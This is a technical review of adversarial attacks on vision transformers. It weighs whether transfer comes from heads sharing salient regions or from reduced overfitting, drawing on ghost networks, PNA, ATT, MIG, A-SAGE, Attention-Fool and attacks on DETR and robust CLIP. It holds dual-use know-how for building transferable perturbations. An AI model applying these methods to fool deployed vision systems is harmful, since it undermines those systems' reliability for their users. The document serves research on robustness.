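Permuting the heads changes only the second part. If all 12 heads are shuffled and every order is equally likely, the second part averages to zero because the remainders add up to zero across the layer. For a given input, the layer averaged over permutations therefore behaves as if every head used the average map.

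The running total in MI-FGSM could make this useful. In the ordinary attack, the gradient passes through the same pairs of maps and values in every round, so the quirks of those pairs build up along with the rest of the gradient. With permutation, the quirks change from round to round. Suppose, as a simplification, that each round's gradient is the sum of a constant part and an independent random part. After ten rounds, the constant part has grown tenfold, but the random part has typically grown by a factor of only √10, or about 3.2. The finished perturbation would then depend more on what the heads have in common and less on any one of them, much as Liu and colleagues suggest.

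This would explain why partly similar heads are useful and why the benefit disappears when the shuffling is too disruptive. It would also answer part of the objection about identical maps, since permutation averages away the differences and leaves the common component.

But the common component doesn't necessarily fall on the object. In the later layers of a supervised ViT-B/16, the average map would mostly show the scattered patches that Walmer and colleagues found. The algebra separates what the heads share from what they don't, whether the shared part falls on a dog or on the grass behind it.

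The constant part of the gradient also includes much more than shared attention. Permutation doesn't change the value matrices, the feed-forward networks, the residual connections or the classifier. At p = 0.5, it also leaves about half the layers unshuffled in each round. A perturbation could exploit any of these and still benefit from the averaging.

### Random variation as an explanation

The same arithmetic applies to any random change that makes the gradient vary without destroying the signal. Li, Bai and colleagues (2018) used this idea on convolutional networks years before the permutation experiment, in *Learning Transferable Adversarial Examples via Ghost Networks*. They built many slightly different surrogates from one trained network and attacked a different one in each round. They called these variants ghost networks because nobody has to train or store them.

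They created the variants in two ways, neither of which involves attention. They inserted dropout, which sets randomly chosen values inside the network to zero, throughout Inception-v3 and Inception-v4. In networks with residual connections, such as ResNet-50, they instead multiplied the vector carried by each connection by a random number close to 1.

They tested the attack on 5,000 ImageNet images that all nine of their models classified correctly, using a perturbation limit of 8/255 and ten steps. The table gives MI-FGSM's average success rate, in percent, against models other than the surrogate. All three versions of the attack take the same amount of computation.

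| Surrogate | Original network throughout | One ghost network throughout | A different ghost network in each round |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 29.4 | 17.4 | 39.4 |
| ResNet-101 | 31.3 | 19.9 | 40.1 |
| Inception-v3 | 13.7 | 5.6 | 17.6 |
| Inception-v4 | 18.4 | 7.2 | 22.4 |

A single ghost network is a worse surrogate than the original network because random changes have damaged it. Switching to a new ghost network in each round nevertheless gives better results than using the original, so the benefit must come from the variety. Using ten ghost networks in every round, a hundred altogether, raised the rate for ResNet-50 further, to 50.6 percent, but took ten times as much computation.

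Liu and colleagues' procedure has the same structure. It changes the surrogate at random, computes one gradient and then changes the surrogate again in the next round. They say they redraw the permutation to promote diversity in the attention patterns. They also cite Ghost Networks as a way of simulating model variation, and their ghost experts apply a similar form of dropout to the feed-forward networks. Like permutation, this dropout gives the best results at a moderate level of disruption, although the feed-forward networks have no heads that could agree on a region.

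Wang and colleagues report that attacks on variants of a single network tend to do worse than other attacks on several networks, which they attribute mainly to the variants being too similar. If head permutation works because of random variation, heads that were too similar would hinder the attacker, which is nearly the opposite of what the shared-region explanation suggests.

*Proving Common Mechanisms Shared by Twelve Methods of Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2022) argues that dropout helps because it weakens interactions between parts of a perturbation, meaning effects that appear only when several altered pixels occur together. On this account, an attack on ghost networks relies less on precise combinations of changes, which are presumably more likely to be specific to one network. The argument is about dropout, so it would take separate evidence to show that shuffling attention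 maps has the same effect.

### The same idea in vision transformers

In *ViT-EnsembleAttack*, Cao, Lu and colleagues (2025) attacked four surrogate vision transformers at once: ViT-B/16, PiT-B, Visformer-S and a distilled DeiT-Base. They varied the surrogates with three random operations. One switches off whole attention heads, another multiplies each attention score by a random factor, and the third mixes the output of a layer's feed-forward network with a randomly reordered copy of itself.

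Each operation improved transfer when used alone. Together, without Cao and colleagues' other improvements, they raised the average success rate from 70.5 to 93.4 percent against other vision transformers and from 48.1 to 78.8 percent against a group of mostly convolutional networks. These averages cover four basic attacks, including I-FGSM and MI-FGSM.

Leaving out the feed-forward operation hurt transfer most. Cao and colleagues believe this is because the other two operations both act on attention, so the surrogates vary less without it. If transfer depended mainly on information shared among heads, one might expect the attention operations to matter more.

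These gains are hard to compare with those from head permutation. Cao and colleagues tuned the amount of randomness for each surrogate by testing how well the resulting perturbations transferred to the other three. They also computed two gradients for each of the three variants of each surrogate, or 24 gradients per round instead of the usual four, so the attack took six times as much computation. The extra gradients would have been useless without randomness, however, because repeating the calculation on an unchanged network gives the same gradient.

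Dropping heads is also slightly ambiguous evidence. Like permuting them, it could prevent the perturbation from relying on specific heads and so favour whatever information the remaining heads provide. This reading is compatible with random variation, which explains why averaging improves transfer but not what kind of information survives the averaging. Liu and colleagues make a claim about that information, and a higher success rate alone can't identify it.

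### Experiments that could separate the explanations

Removing the randomness could help show whether shared attention or variety makes perturbations transfer. A researcher could replace every attention map in a layer with the layer's average map and use the same network in all ten rounds. If shared attention is responsible, this surrogate should beat the original, provided that it still classifies images well. If variety is responsible, it should do no better than the original and probably worse, like a single ghost network.

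Another test could be to choose which heads to swap. Swapping only the most similar heads would barely change the surrogate, so the variation explanation predicts a small effect. Swapping heads that differ more should help until it damages the surrogate too much. Choosing which layers to permute could provide a similar test, because heads tend to be more alike in late layers. Liu and colleagues select layers at random and report one result for all of them, which hides any such pattern.

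Head permutation should also be compared with randomness added elsewhere in the model. For instance, one could drop feed-forward neurons until the surrogate loses as much clean accuracy as it does under permutation, then compare how well the two attacks transfer with the same amount of compute. If permutation transferred better, that would indicate that heads play a special role. To connect that role with salient regions, a researcher would still have to measure how much the heads' attention overlaps on the object in each image, and check whether permutation helps most on images with more overlap.

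## Do other transfer attacks support the shared-region explanation?

Other transfer attacks give the explanation only partial support. Several work better when they ignore or shrink part of the gradient that passes through the surrogate's attention, so some of attention's contribution is probably specific to the surrogate. Attacks that push the surrogate's attention off the object tend to transfer better, as the explanation predicts, but the gains are small where researchers have measured them separately. One attack even improves transfer by adding the areas that a network mostly overlooks.

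The shared-region explanation requires agreement both between heads and between networks. If the surrogate's heads agreed on regions that only the surrogate uses, the perturbation would be tied more closely to that network. Researchers who design transfer attacks rarely compare heads, so their results are mostly about agreement between networks.

### Ignoring how attention responds

Pay No Attention (PNA), which Wei and colleagues proposed in 2021, skips the gradient of the attention maps. A head's output is O = AV, where A is the attention map and V contains the value vectors. When the pixels change slightly, the product rule gives

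$$dO = (dA)\,V + A\,(dV)$$

The first term is the effect of a change in where the head attends, and the second is the effect of a change in the information it collects. Skipping the gradient of the map drops the first term and treats A as constant.

Suppose a head puts 0.7 of its attention on a patch with the value 1 and 0.3 on a patch with the value 0, so its output is 0.7. A pixel change that moves 0.1 of the attention to the second patch lowers the output by 0.1, and one that reduces the first patch's value to 0.9 lowers it by 0.07. PNA takes only the change in the patch's value into account.

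But the remaining term still contains A, so patches that receive a lot of attention also receive a large part of the gradient. The perturbation can therefore still exploit a region that the heads share. If PNA improves transfer, this suggests that the way a surrogate's attention responds to small changes is specific to that surrogate, but it doesn't show that the regions it attends to are also specific to it.

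*Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attack on Vision Transformer* (Ming, Ren and colleagues, 2024) compared PNA with other attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images, using the usual perturbation limit of 16/255 and ten rounds. The table gives each attack's average success rate (%) against seven vision transformers other than the surrogate. TGR and ATT rescale gradients instead of only skipping them, as PNA does.

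| Surrogate | MI-FGSM | Variance tuning | PNA | TGR | ATT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16 | 49.9 | 62.4 | 62.8 | 69.8 | 77.4 |
| PiT-B | 36.7 | 51.1 | 63.9 | 78.7 | 85.9 |
| CaiT-S/24 | 70.1 | 76.2 | 79.2 | 84.8 | 91.2 |
| Visformer-S | 42.5 | 55.2 | 54.9 | 62.7 | 67.0 |

PNA beats MI-FGSM by 9.1 to 27.2 points. Variance tuning does almost exactly as well as PNA when the surrogate is ViT-B/16 or Visformer-S, although it corrects the gradient at the pixels and doesn't modify attention. It also does slightly better than PNA against seven convolutional networks when the surrogate is ViT-B/16 (36.0 percent to 33.4). PNA has a clear lead only with PiT-B, so the attention gradient may be a bigger problem in some surrogates than others.

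PNA doesn't always help. Gao, Liu and colleagues tested it with a tighter limit of 8/255 in *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Commonality-Oriented Gradient Optimization* (2025). Averaged over five other vision transformers, PNA raised success from 47.5 to 55.1 percent with ViT-B/16 as the surrogate and from 25.9 to 29.1 percent with Visformer-S. But it lowered success from 73.3 to 68.4 percent with DeiT-B and from 55.2 to 50.6 percent with CaiT-S/24. PNA also fooled DeiT-B and CaiT-S/24 themselves less often, at 91.1 and 82.3 percent, compared with more than 99 percent for MI-FGSM. Dropping part of the gradient probably made the attack too weak for such a small limit.

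### Which gradients cause overfitting?

Zhang and colleagues introduced token gradient regularization (TGR) in 2023. It sets the gradients of the tokens with the most extreme values in each part of a layer to zero, on the theory that extreme gradients make the perturbation fit the surrogate too closely.

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Vision Transformers through Gradient Normalization Scaling*, disagree. When they removed either extreme or mild gradients from ViT-B/16, they concluded that the mild ones were the main cause of overfitting. Their method, GNS, calculates the average absolute gradient of each channel, then the mean μ and standard deviation σ of those averages. In channels that aren't far above the mean, it rescales each gradient value g:

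$$g' = g \cdot \tanh\left|\frac{g-\mu}{\sigma}\right|$$

A value equal to the mean, μ, becomes zero, while a value one standard deviation away keeps 76 percent of its size and one two standard deviations away keeps 96 percent. The formula shrinks the values nearest the mean the most, and these aren't necessarily the smallest values. Zhu and colleagues report average improvements of 33.54 percent against vision transformers and 42.05 percent against convolutional networks, but these figures include the effect of a separate component that varies the image's high frequencies.

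TGR deletes the largest gradients and GNS shrinks typical ones, yet both seem to improve transfer, so it is hard to tell which gradients are specific to the surrogate. Both methods stop the perturbation from following the surrogate's gradient exactly, which could reduce overfitting whichever values they change. Neither method's success shows that the remaining gradient is concentrated on the object.

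Adaptive token tuning (ATT), Ming and colleagues' method, shrinks the largest gradients instead of deleting them, because they may come from important features. It also cuts off the attention gradient in the deeper layers. Ming and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that shallow layers use general properties of attention, while deep layers use highly model-specific ones. Cutting off the gradient in the deeper layers helped with three of the four surrogates. Ming and colleagues say it did not help with the fourth, Visformer-S, because that network is shallow.

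This fits poorly with the shared-region explanation. In the small vision transformers that researchers have measured, heads are most alike in the late layers. If their agreement helped an attacker, keeping late attention should help too. Late attention may be dispensable because, in supervised networks like ViT-B/16, much of it falls on scattered patches. However, ATT preserves the gradients of the queries, keys and values, so the attack still depends on where the heads attend, as it does with PNA.

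Ming and colleagues also tested which parts of the surrogate benefit from these adjustments. The table shows average success rates for the complete attack with ViT-B/16 as the surrogate, and for versions that leave one part's gradients unadjusted.

| Version | Vision transformers | Convolutional networks | Adversarially trained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete attack | 80.3 | 54.1 | 38.7 |
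| Attention unadjusted | 77.8 | 48.7 | 35.5 |
| Queries, keys and values unadjusted | 79.3 | 51.7 | 37.5 |
| Feed-forward networks unadjusted | 72.1 | 45.5 | 31.0 |

The attack weakens by 8.2 points against vision transformers when it doesn't adjust the feed-forward networks, compared with 2.5 points for attention. Feed-forward networks have no heads, so a shared region can't explain why adjusting them matters most. The result fits a general reduction in overfitting much better.

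*Improving Adversarial Transferability on Vision Transformers via Forward Propagation Refinement* (Ren, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) introduces FPR, a method that changes the attention maps themselves while the surrogate processes the image. FPR makes certain maps more diverse and stabilises the token vectors by accumulating them over earlier rounds. It outperforms the best gradient-only method by up to 7.0 percent on average. If the original maps already pointed to a region that all networks share, we might expect changing them to weaken the attack. But Ren and colleagues note that diversification also makes part of the gradient vanish, so some of the benefit could come from the same source as PNA's.

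### Shared features that aren't regions

Gao and colleagues designed commonality-oriented gradient optimization (COGO) to treat features that networks share differently from features specific to the surrogate. One of its two components weakens the surrogate-specific features. In some surrogates, it compares pairs of gradient channels and weakens those that carry nearly the same information. In others, it reduces the influence of extra tokens that the network uses to learn from a teacher.

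Gao and colleagues treat redundancy between channels as a reason for poor transfer, while Liu and colleagues treat redundancy between heads as something an attacker can exploit. These views don't directly contradict each other, because a channel is a position in a vector and many channels belong to the same head. Still, redundancy inside the surrogate evidently doesn't always help transfer.

The other component strengthens the image's low and middle frequencies, which carry broad shapes more than fine texture. Gao and colleagues argue that vision transformers trained on the same dataset rely on these frequencies in similar ways. The table shows the effect of each component, in percent.

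| Components used | Vision transformers | Convolutional networks | Adversarially trained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 46.6 | 30.5 | 9.8 |
| Suppression of surrogate-specific gradients | 62.4 | 45.9 | 22.8 |
| Strengthening of shared frequencies | 72.6 | 56.2 | 32.2 |
| Both | 78.0 | 63.7 | 36.8 |

The frequency component has the larger effect, so networks may share a sensitivity to certain kinds of pattern, wherever those patterns appear in the image. When Gao and colleagues varied only how much they strengthened the frequencies, with ViT-B/16 as the surrogate, the attack's success rate against CaiT-S/24 ranged from 65.7 to 81.5 percent and was highest at an intermediate strength. The component also adds random noise and a mask, so these may account for some of its gain in the table.

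One of their results does support intervening on attention. They apply the suppression to the queries, keys and values, and when they extended it to the feed-forward networks, average success fell from 57.9 to 46.4 percent. In ATT, by contrast, adjusting the feed-forward networks helped most, so the best place to modify a surrogate seems to depend on the modification.

### Dropping heads at random

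ViT-EnsembleAttack, by Cao and colleagues, does drop attention heads. It gives each head a random number between 0 and 1 and drops the head if the number is below a threshold. Dropping heads improves transfer on its own, but the paper shows the size of that improvement only in a chart. The exact averages it reports are for head dropping combined with two other random operations.

They say that dropping a head sets its attention score matrix to all zeros, but the effect of this is slightly unclear. If it happens after softmax, the head contributes nothing. If it happens before softmax, every token gets the same weight, so the head still passes on information but no longer prefers any region.

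As with head permutation, the improvement could come from information the heads share or simply from varying the surrogate.

### Pushing attention away from the object

Momentum integrated gradients (MIG) starts from the idea that networks agree on the salient region. In 2023, Ma, Li and colleagues, in *Transferable Adversarial Attack for Both Vision Transformers and Convolutional Networks*, replaced the ordinary gradient in the momentum attack with integrated gradients, a method for estimating how much each pixel contributes to a prediction. For pixel value i of an image x, and a baseline image b that is usually black,

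$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i-b_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(b+\xi(x-b)\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\xi$$

The integral averages the gradient along a straight path from the baseline to the image. Ma and colleagues approximate it with 20 points on this path. With a black baseline, these points are copies of the image at 5, 10, and so on up to 100 percent of its brightness.

They observed that integrated gradients are more alike across networks than ordinary gradients. In one example image, two convolutional networks and two vision transformers all highlight the salient region. After an attack computed on a DeiT-S surrogate, both DeiT-S and a ViT-B victim give more weight to the background. This would be expected if the perturbation harmed evidence that both networks use, but the examples don't show how often this happens or whether the heads within each network agree.

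On 5,000 images that all the surrogates classified correctly, MIG transferred much better than the ordinary momentum attack. With DeiT-B as the surrogate, its average success rate was 30.1 percentage points higher against convolutional networks and 21.9 percentage points higher against vision transformers.

It is less certain that the gain comes from targeting the salient region. Ma and colleagues point out that two networks with identical outputs for every input have identical integrated gradients. But such networks also have identical ordinary gradients, because equal functions have equal derivatives, so this property can't explain why integrated gradients do better.

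The factor (xᵢ − bᵢ) also has little effect on the attack. With a black baseline, it is the pixel's brightness, which is never negative and usually changes little between rounds. The attack uses only the sign of the running total, so multiplying by this factor rarely changes the direction of a step. Salient pixels don't take larger steps either, because every pixel value moves by the same amount in each round. MIG is therefore close to averaging the gradient over 20 dimmed copies of the image, which could reduce overfitting even if networks didn't share a salient region.

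A-SAGE acts on attention more directly. Zheng, Li and Liu, in *Manipulating the Mind's Eye*, designed it to change a network's label and also make the explanation of that label misleading. One of its losses spreads out the attention of every head in every layer by increasing its entropy:

$$H(a_i) = -\sum_{j=1}^{N} A_{ij}\log_2 A_{ij}$$

The entropy of a query token's attention is zero if all of it goes to one token. For the 197 tokens of ViT-B/16, the maximum is 7.6 bits, when every token gets the same weight. Attention maps that are nearly uniform are also nearly identical to each other, so if the attack succeeds in spreading attention, it makes the heads' maps more alike, even if they differed beforehand.

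Another loss is based on each patch's relevance, estimated by tracing the label back through the network. The attack lowers the relevance of the patches that mattered most for the original label and raises that of the others. Zheng and colleagues measured the effect of both losses with a distilled DeiT as the surrogate. The figures are average success rates in percent.

| Losses used | Vision transformers | Convolutional networks | Networks without attention or convolution |
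|---|---|---|---|
| Classification loss only | 76.0 | 30.6 | 59.8 |
| With spread-out attention | 79.9 | 36.5 | 64.6 |
| With changed relevance | 80.0 | 36.9 | 65.0 |
| With both | 83.0 | 39.9 | 68.2 |

The averages for vision transformers appear to include the surrogate. The full attack's 83.0 percent matches the average over all eight transformers in the main results, while the seven victims alone average 80.6 percent.

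Spreading out the surrogate's attention raises attack success by 5.9 points against convolutional networks, which have no attention heads. This is some of the best support for the shared-region explanation, because it suggests that the perturbation damages evidence these networks also use. But the relevance loss, which distinguishes important patches from the rest, does hardly any better than the entropy loss, which spreads attention without regard to importance. Knowing which patches matter most therefore seems to add little. An extra loss might also help simply by keeping the perturbation from overfitting to the surrogate's classification loss.

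The results are weaker with ViT-B/16, the surrogate that Liu and colleagues used. A-SAGE averages 43.2 percent against seven other transformers, above MI-FGSM's 40.6 percent, but only 19.4 percent against two ResNets, below MI-FGSM's 29.6 percent. Zheng and colleagues suggest that ViT-B's attention is more diffuse to begin with, so the attack has less concentrated attention to exploit.

They also report much larger gains with other surrogates, but these depend on an unusually weak baseline. With CaiT-S as the surrogate and ViT-B as the victim, their attack succeeds 79.4 percent of the time, compared with 14.8 percent for MI-FGSM. Ming and colleagues measured 70.9 percent for MI-FGSM on what appears to be the same pair of networks, with the same perturbation limit.

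### Areas that one network overlooks

In *Boosting Adversarial Transferability via Ensemble Non-Attention*, Zou, Liu and colleagues (2025) start from nearly the opposite observation to Ma and colleagues. They report that networks of the same type attend to similar areas, while convolutional networks and vision transformers often attend to quite different ones. By "attention" they mean areas found with Grad-CAM. This method combines a network's internal features with their gradients to show which parts of the image support a label. These areas are closer to the salient region than an attention map is, but they don't distinguish between heads.

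They tested the observation on 1,000 ImageNet images by replacing the area most important to ResNet-18 with random noise. As they enlarged the masked area, accuracy fell by up to 30 percent for convolutional networks but by no more than 10 percent for vision transformers. The transformers may rely on other parts of the image, or they may be less affected by missing patches, as Liu and colleagues found when they removed up to half of a ViT's patch tokens. Masking the area most important to a ViT and testing the convolutional networks would help distinguish these explanations.

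The resulting attack, NAMEA, uses two vision transformers and two convolutional networks as surrogates. It computes one gradient from the current image and another after replacing the chosen surrogate's most important area with noise. It then adds the two, using the second gradient only outside the replaced area. The perturbation can therefore target both the area the surrogate relies on most and the areas it uses when that one is hidden.

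NAMEA's average success rate is 9.6 points higher than that of SMER, an earlier attack that uses several surrogates. Success falls by 9.2 points without the masked-image step and by 7.4 points without the ordinary-image step, so the overlooked areas seem at least as useful as the preferred ones.

Zou and colleagues also tested whether any second version of the image would work as well. Using only the most important area or random patches for the second gradient worked less well, as did randomly rearranging the image. These comparisons suggest that the extra areas contribute something beyond variety, but they aren't perfectly matched. A patch of the size they used covers only one sixteenth of a 224 by 224 image, so if they kept one patch at a time, that version showed much less of the image than one with only its most important area masked.

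The result counts against the idea that one small region accounts for transfer, but transfer could still depend on the networks attending to the same object. NAMEA masks only the strongest part of the Grad-CAM map, so much of the object could remain visible, and the attack succeeds less often when the mask grows too large. Two networks could both attend to a dog, for example, even if one recognises it mainly by its head and the other mainly by its body.

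### Which results fit which explanation?

The gains below are in percentage points, except for FPR's, which is the percentage Ren and colleagues report. They come from tests with different surrogates, victims and perturbation limits, so they can't be used to rank the attacks.

| Result | Gain over its own baseline | Shared salient regions | Less overfitting to the surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PNA skips the attention gradient | 9.1 to 27.2, but negative in some tests | Compatible, because the maps still direct the gradient | Fits |
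| TGR deletes extreme gradients | 14.7 to 42.0 | Little bearing | Fits |
| GNS shrinks mild gradients | Reported with a frequency component | Little bearing | Fits |
| ATT adjusts gradients and cuts off deep attention | 21.1 to 49.2 | Fits poorly | Fits |
| FPR diversifies attention maps | Up to 7.0 percent on average | Fits poorly if the original maps were the source of transfer | Fits |
| COGO suppresses surrogate-specific gradients | 15.7 | Little bearing | Fits |
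| Cao and colleagues drop heads | Shown only in a chart | Fits | Fits |
| MIG uses integrated gradients | 21.9 against vision transformers | Fits | Fits |
| A-SAGE spreads out attention | 3.9 against vision transformers | Fits, except with ViT-B/16 | Fits |
| NAMEA adds overlooked areas | 9.2 | Fits a shared object but not a shared part of it | Fits |

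## Do some heads matter more than others under attack?

Heads probably differ in importance under attack, but few researchers have tested them one at a time. An attacker with access to a vision transformer's parameters can mislead it through many heads and layers, which fits Liu and colleagues' suggestion that perturbations don't rely on specific heads. But in the first layer of one robust version of CLIP, some heads protect the network from perturbations while a few slightly weaken it. Researchers have also traced CLIP's response to misleading written words back to particular heads.

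A small perturbation changes every pixel slightly, a patch attack replaces one square of the image with arbitrary content, and a typographic attack adds a readable word. Liu and colleagues' suggestion is about small perturbations, so evidence from patch and typographic attacks applies to it only indirectly.

### Why ordinary gradients barely change attention

A head's gradient has one term for changes in the attention map, which PNA omits, and one for changes in the value vectors. *Give Me Your Attention* (Lovisotto, Finnie and colleagues, 2022) compared the two terms in ViT-B on 100 ImageNet images. The map term was typically 3 to 10 percent as large as the value term in layers 1 to 11, and 25 percent as large in layer 12.

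Softmax explains why. If a patch has attention weight w, a tiny increase in its score raises the weight at a rate of w(1 − w), which is 0.25 when w is 0.5 but only 0.0099 when w is 0.01. To raise the weight from 0.01 to 0.99, an attacker has to add about 9.2 to the score, and the first part of that increase has almost no effect on the loss. An attack that follows the gradient therefore mostly changes the value vectors and leaves the attention maps nearly unchanged.

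These figures are medians, so the map term can be much larger for some tokens and heads. That may be why PNA can change transfer so much. The term is also largest in the late layers, where Ming and colleagues found that cutting it off helped with most surrogates.

### Pulling heads towards a patch

Lovisotto and colleagues designed an attack called Attention-Fool to target attention directly. The attacker fills one 16 by 16 square in the top left corner of the image and tries to make every token attend to it. This turns the square into an artificial attention sink. The attack keeps the usual classification loss and adds a loss based on the scores before softmax, where the gradient doesn't shrink. For head h in layer l, with n query tokens and the patch at position i*, the added loss is the average score that the queries give the patch:

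$$\mathcal{L}^{hl} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} B^{hl}_{j i^*}$$

Here B is the head's table of scores. Some heads produce much larger scores than others, so Lovisotto and colleagues first rescale the queries and keys of every head to an average length of 1. The full attack lowers ViT-B's accuracy from 85.0 percent on clean images to 0.1 percent. Without the rescaling, accuracy falls only to 81.6 percent.

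Lovisotto and colleagues could not know in advance which head would be most vulnerable, and they doubted that fooling one head would be enough. They therefore combined the losses of all heads with a smooth maximum, log Σ exp(ℒ), which gives more weight to heads with higher losses. If two heads have losses of 2 and 0, the first gets 88 percent of the weight. A plain average would give each head half, and a hard maximum would ignore the second head.

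They tried all nine combinations of these methods across layers and heads. The table shows percent accuracy under attack, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

| Across layers | Across heads | ViT-B | DeiT-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth maximum | Smooth maximum | 0.1 | 19.3 |
| Smooth maximum | Average | 0.2 | 17.8 |
| Smooth maximum | Hard maximum | 3.3 | 36.6 |
| Average | Smooth maximum | 0.0 | 18.3 |
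| Average | Average | 0.1 | 17.5 |
| Average | Hard maximum | 2.4 | 23.8 |
| Hard maximum | Smooth maximum | 15.6 | 27.1 |
| Hard maximum | Average | 13.8 | 26.1 |
| Hard maximum | Hard maximum | 45.5 | 58.5 |
| No attention loss | No attention loss | 3.1 | 16.8 |

The smooth maximum, which favours the most vulnerable heads, and the plain average both work well, but the two methods may have been nearly the same in practice. After rescaling, if the patch's key has average length, each head's average dot product lies between −1 and 1. Dividing by √64 = 8 puts each head's loss between −1/8 and 1/8. The smooth maximum can then give one head at most e^0.25, or 1.28, times as much weight as another. The ratio could reach 10 only if the patch's key were about nine times as long as the average key. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about what would happen if an attacker strongly favoured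 a few heads.

The hard maximum favours one head, and using it across both layers and heads works much worse than leaving out the attention loss. But it picks the head that already gives the patch the highest scores, and that head may have little influence on the label.

None of the nine combinations improves the attack on DeiT-B. Lovisotto and colleagues did better with a loss that targets only the CLS token's attention to the patch, which lowered accuracy from 16.8 to 13.1 percent. This suggests the CLS row can matter more than the rest of the attention map.

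Targeting one layer at a time also gave uneven results. ViT-B's accuracy under attack was 0.0 percent when the attack targeted layer 1, 39.1 percent for layer 2 and 1.0 percent for layer 12. For DeiT-B, layer 8 was the best target and layer 2 was the worst. The attack can work through many layers, but the best one depends on the network. Lovisotto and colleagues combined all the heads in each layer for this test, so it doesn't rank individual heads.

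The patch doesn't need to cover the object either. With the CLS loss, ViT-B's accuracy was 0.1 percent with the patch in the corner and 0.2 percent with it in the centre. ResNet-50, which the researchers attacked with the classification loss alone, kept 49.0 percent accuracy with the patch in the corner and 31.1 percent with it in the centre. Attention can spread the effect of a corner patch across the whole image, so this attack doesn't require the heads to share a salient region.

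### Small perturbations of a detector's attention

In *Corrupting Attention*, Jayasundara, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) also attacked attention directly, but with a perturbation of at most 8/255 over the whole image. Their main target was DETR, a network that finds and labels objects. In DETR, a convolutional network first processes the image, then a transformer encoder relates the positions to each other, and a decoder produces the boxes and labels.

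The attack takes the clean image's attention scores for the tokens inside DETR's boxes and creates a corrupted version of them. It then searches for a perturbation that minimizes the squared difference between the real and corrupted scores, averaged over all heads. The loss doesn't include the detector's predictions. The table shows mean average precision, the standard detection score, which combines how well the detector finds, labels and locates objects.

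| Corruption | Effect on each token's attention scores | DETR's detection score |
|---|---|---|
| None | Unchanged | 42.1 |
| Random noise in the pixels | No target | 39.9 |
| Dispersion | All scores become equal | 0.97 |
| Re-ranking | The order of the scores is reversed | 1.28 |
| Peak suppression | The highest score goes to the least attended position | 2.48 |
| Permutation | The scores move to random positions | 2.58 |

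The permutation here moves scores between positions in the image within each head, whereas Liu and colleagues move whole maps between heads.

All four corruptions nearly stop the detector from working, and attacking a single encoder layer was also enough to do this. Using dispersion, Jayasundara and colleagues reduced the score to 0.97 by attacking only the last layer and to 7.36 by attacking only the third, the least effective target. Attacking all six layers together reduced it to 1.03, no better than attacking the last layer alone.

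They conclude that the weakness lies in attention itself. Their experiment doesn't fully establish this, because the perturbation passes through the convolutional network before it reaches the encoder, which changes the features from which the encoder computes the queries, keys and values. Corrupted values could therefore account for much of the damage. Random noise is a weak control because it has little effect on the detector anyway. A stricter test would insert only the corrupted attention maps into a run on the clean image.

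The perturbations transferred to a different detector, reducing its score from 49.2 to 12.19. This detector is also called DINO but is unrelated to the self-supervised network. It uses a different kind of attention, in which each token attends to a few learned positions. But both detectors in this test first process the image with a ResNet-50, so the transfer could come from that shared design and not from their attention.

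### Many usable heads, unequal contributions

Averaging a loss over all heads can show that an attack works through the heads together, but not how much each one contributes. Suppose an attacker has to reduce the lead of the label "dog" by 6 points. Two heads can each reduce it by 5 points, and ten others can each reduce it by 1. The attack can succeed without the two strong heads, since the other ten can reduce the lead by 10 points together. But if the attacker uses all 12 heads, the two strong ones account for half of the 20-point reduction.

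Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Hijacking*, found something similar in models that answer questions about images, although the heads they studied are in the language model that writes the answer. An ordinary attack made a few heads in the middle layers attend more to the image and left the others almost unchanged. Their attack pushes a random 40 percent of the heads towards the image. It worked with many different selections, and the choice of heads mattered less than the choice of layers. They mainly tested whether one perturbed image keeps working when the question changes, not whether it fools a different model.

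### Which heads protect a robust network?

In *What Makes VLMs Robust?*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give the most direct evidence about individual heads. They studied which parts of FARE, a version of CLIP trained further on adversarial images, make it more robust than standard CLIP. They replaced parts of standard CLIP with the corresponding parts of FARE, starting from the input, and attacked each resulting model with perturbations of up to 4/255.

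On Caltech256, a collection of object photographs, standard CLIP classified none of the attacked images correctly. Replacing the layer that turns patches into tokens raised accuracy to 55.0 percent. Also replacing the first attention block raised it by another 25.7 points, to 80.7 percent, and replacing later parts added little. The gain from the attention block might have been larger or smaller if the researchers had replaced it first.

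Shapley values, which come from game theory, deal with this dependence on order. A head's Shapley value is its average contribution over every order in which the heads could join the network. For a layer with n heads, where v(S) is the accuracy with only the heads in set S switched on, the value of head h is

$$\phi_h = \sum_{S \not\ni h} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{h\})-v(S)\big]$$

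Suppose a model's accuracy on a set of attacked images is 20 percent without heads A and B, 60 percent with A alone, 50 percent with B alone and 70 percent with both. Adding A first raises accuracy by 40 points, and adding it second raises accuracy by 20, so its Shapley value is the average, 30. B adds 30 points if it comes first and 10 if it comes second, so its value is 20. The two values sum to the 50-point gain from adding both heads.

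Switching off one head at a time would give different results. Removing A from the complete layer causes a 20-point drop and removing B causes a 10-point drop, which leaves 20 of the 50 points unexplained. This is because the two heads partly do the same job, so each can compensate when the other is removed. The head removal experiments on clean images have the same limitation. A negative Shapley value would mean the network does better, on average, without the head.

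Nie and colleagues calculated Shapley values for FARE's first-layer heads on adversarial Caltech256 images, but they show the values only in a chart, without exact numbers. Most heads have positive values, meaning they make the network more robust. A small minority have negative values and reduce robustness slightly. The most helpful heads attend strongly to plain white regions, which are often background. The harmful heads spread their attention more widely and follow the content of the image, as the heads of standard CLIP do.

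This is good evidence that heads in the same layer can affect robustness differently, but weaker evidence that attending to white regions makes a head helpful. Nie and colleagues call the analysis causal, but they infer the link between white regions and helpfulness from the attention maps of the heads with the most extreme Shapley values. Redirecting a harmful head towards a white region and measuring robustness again would test that link. They also don't specify what replaces a head that is switched off, which can affect Shapley values.

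FARE's first attention block passes on nearly the same information whatever the picture shows, which helps explain why these heads might be useful. For two unrelated photographs, the block's outputs had a cosine similarity of 0.985, compared with 0.37 for standard CLIP. An attacker therefore has little to corrupt in that block.

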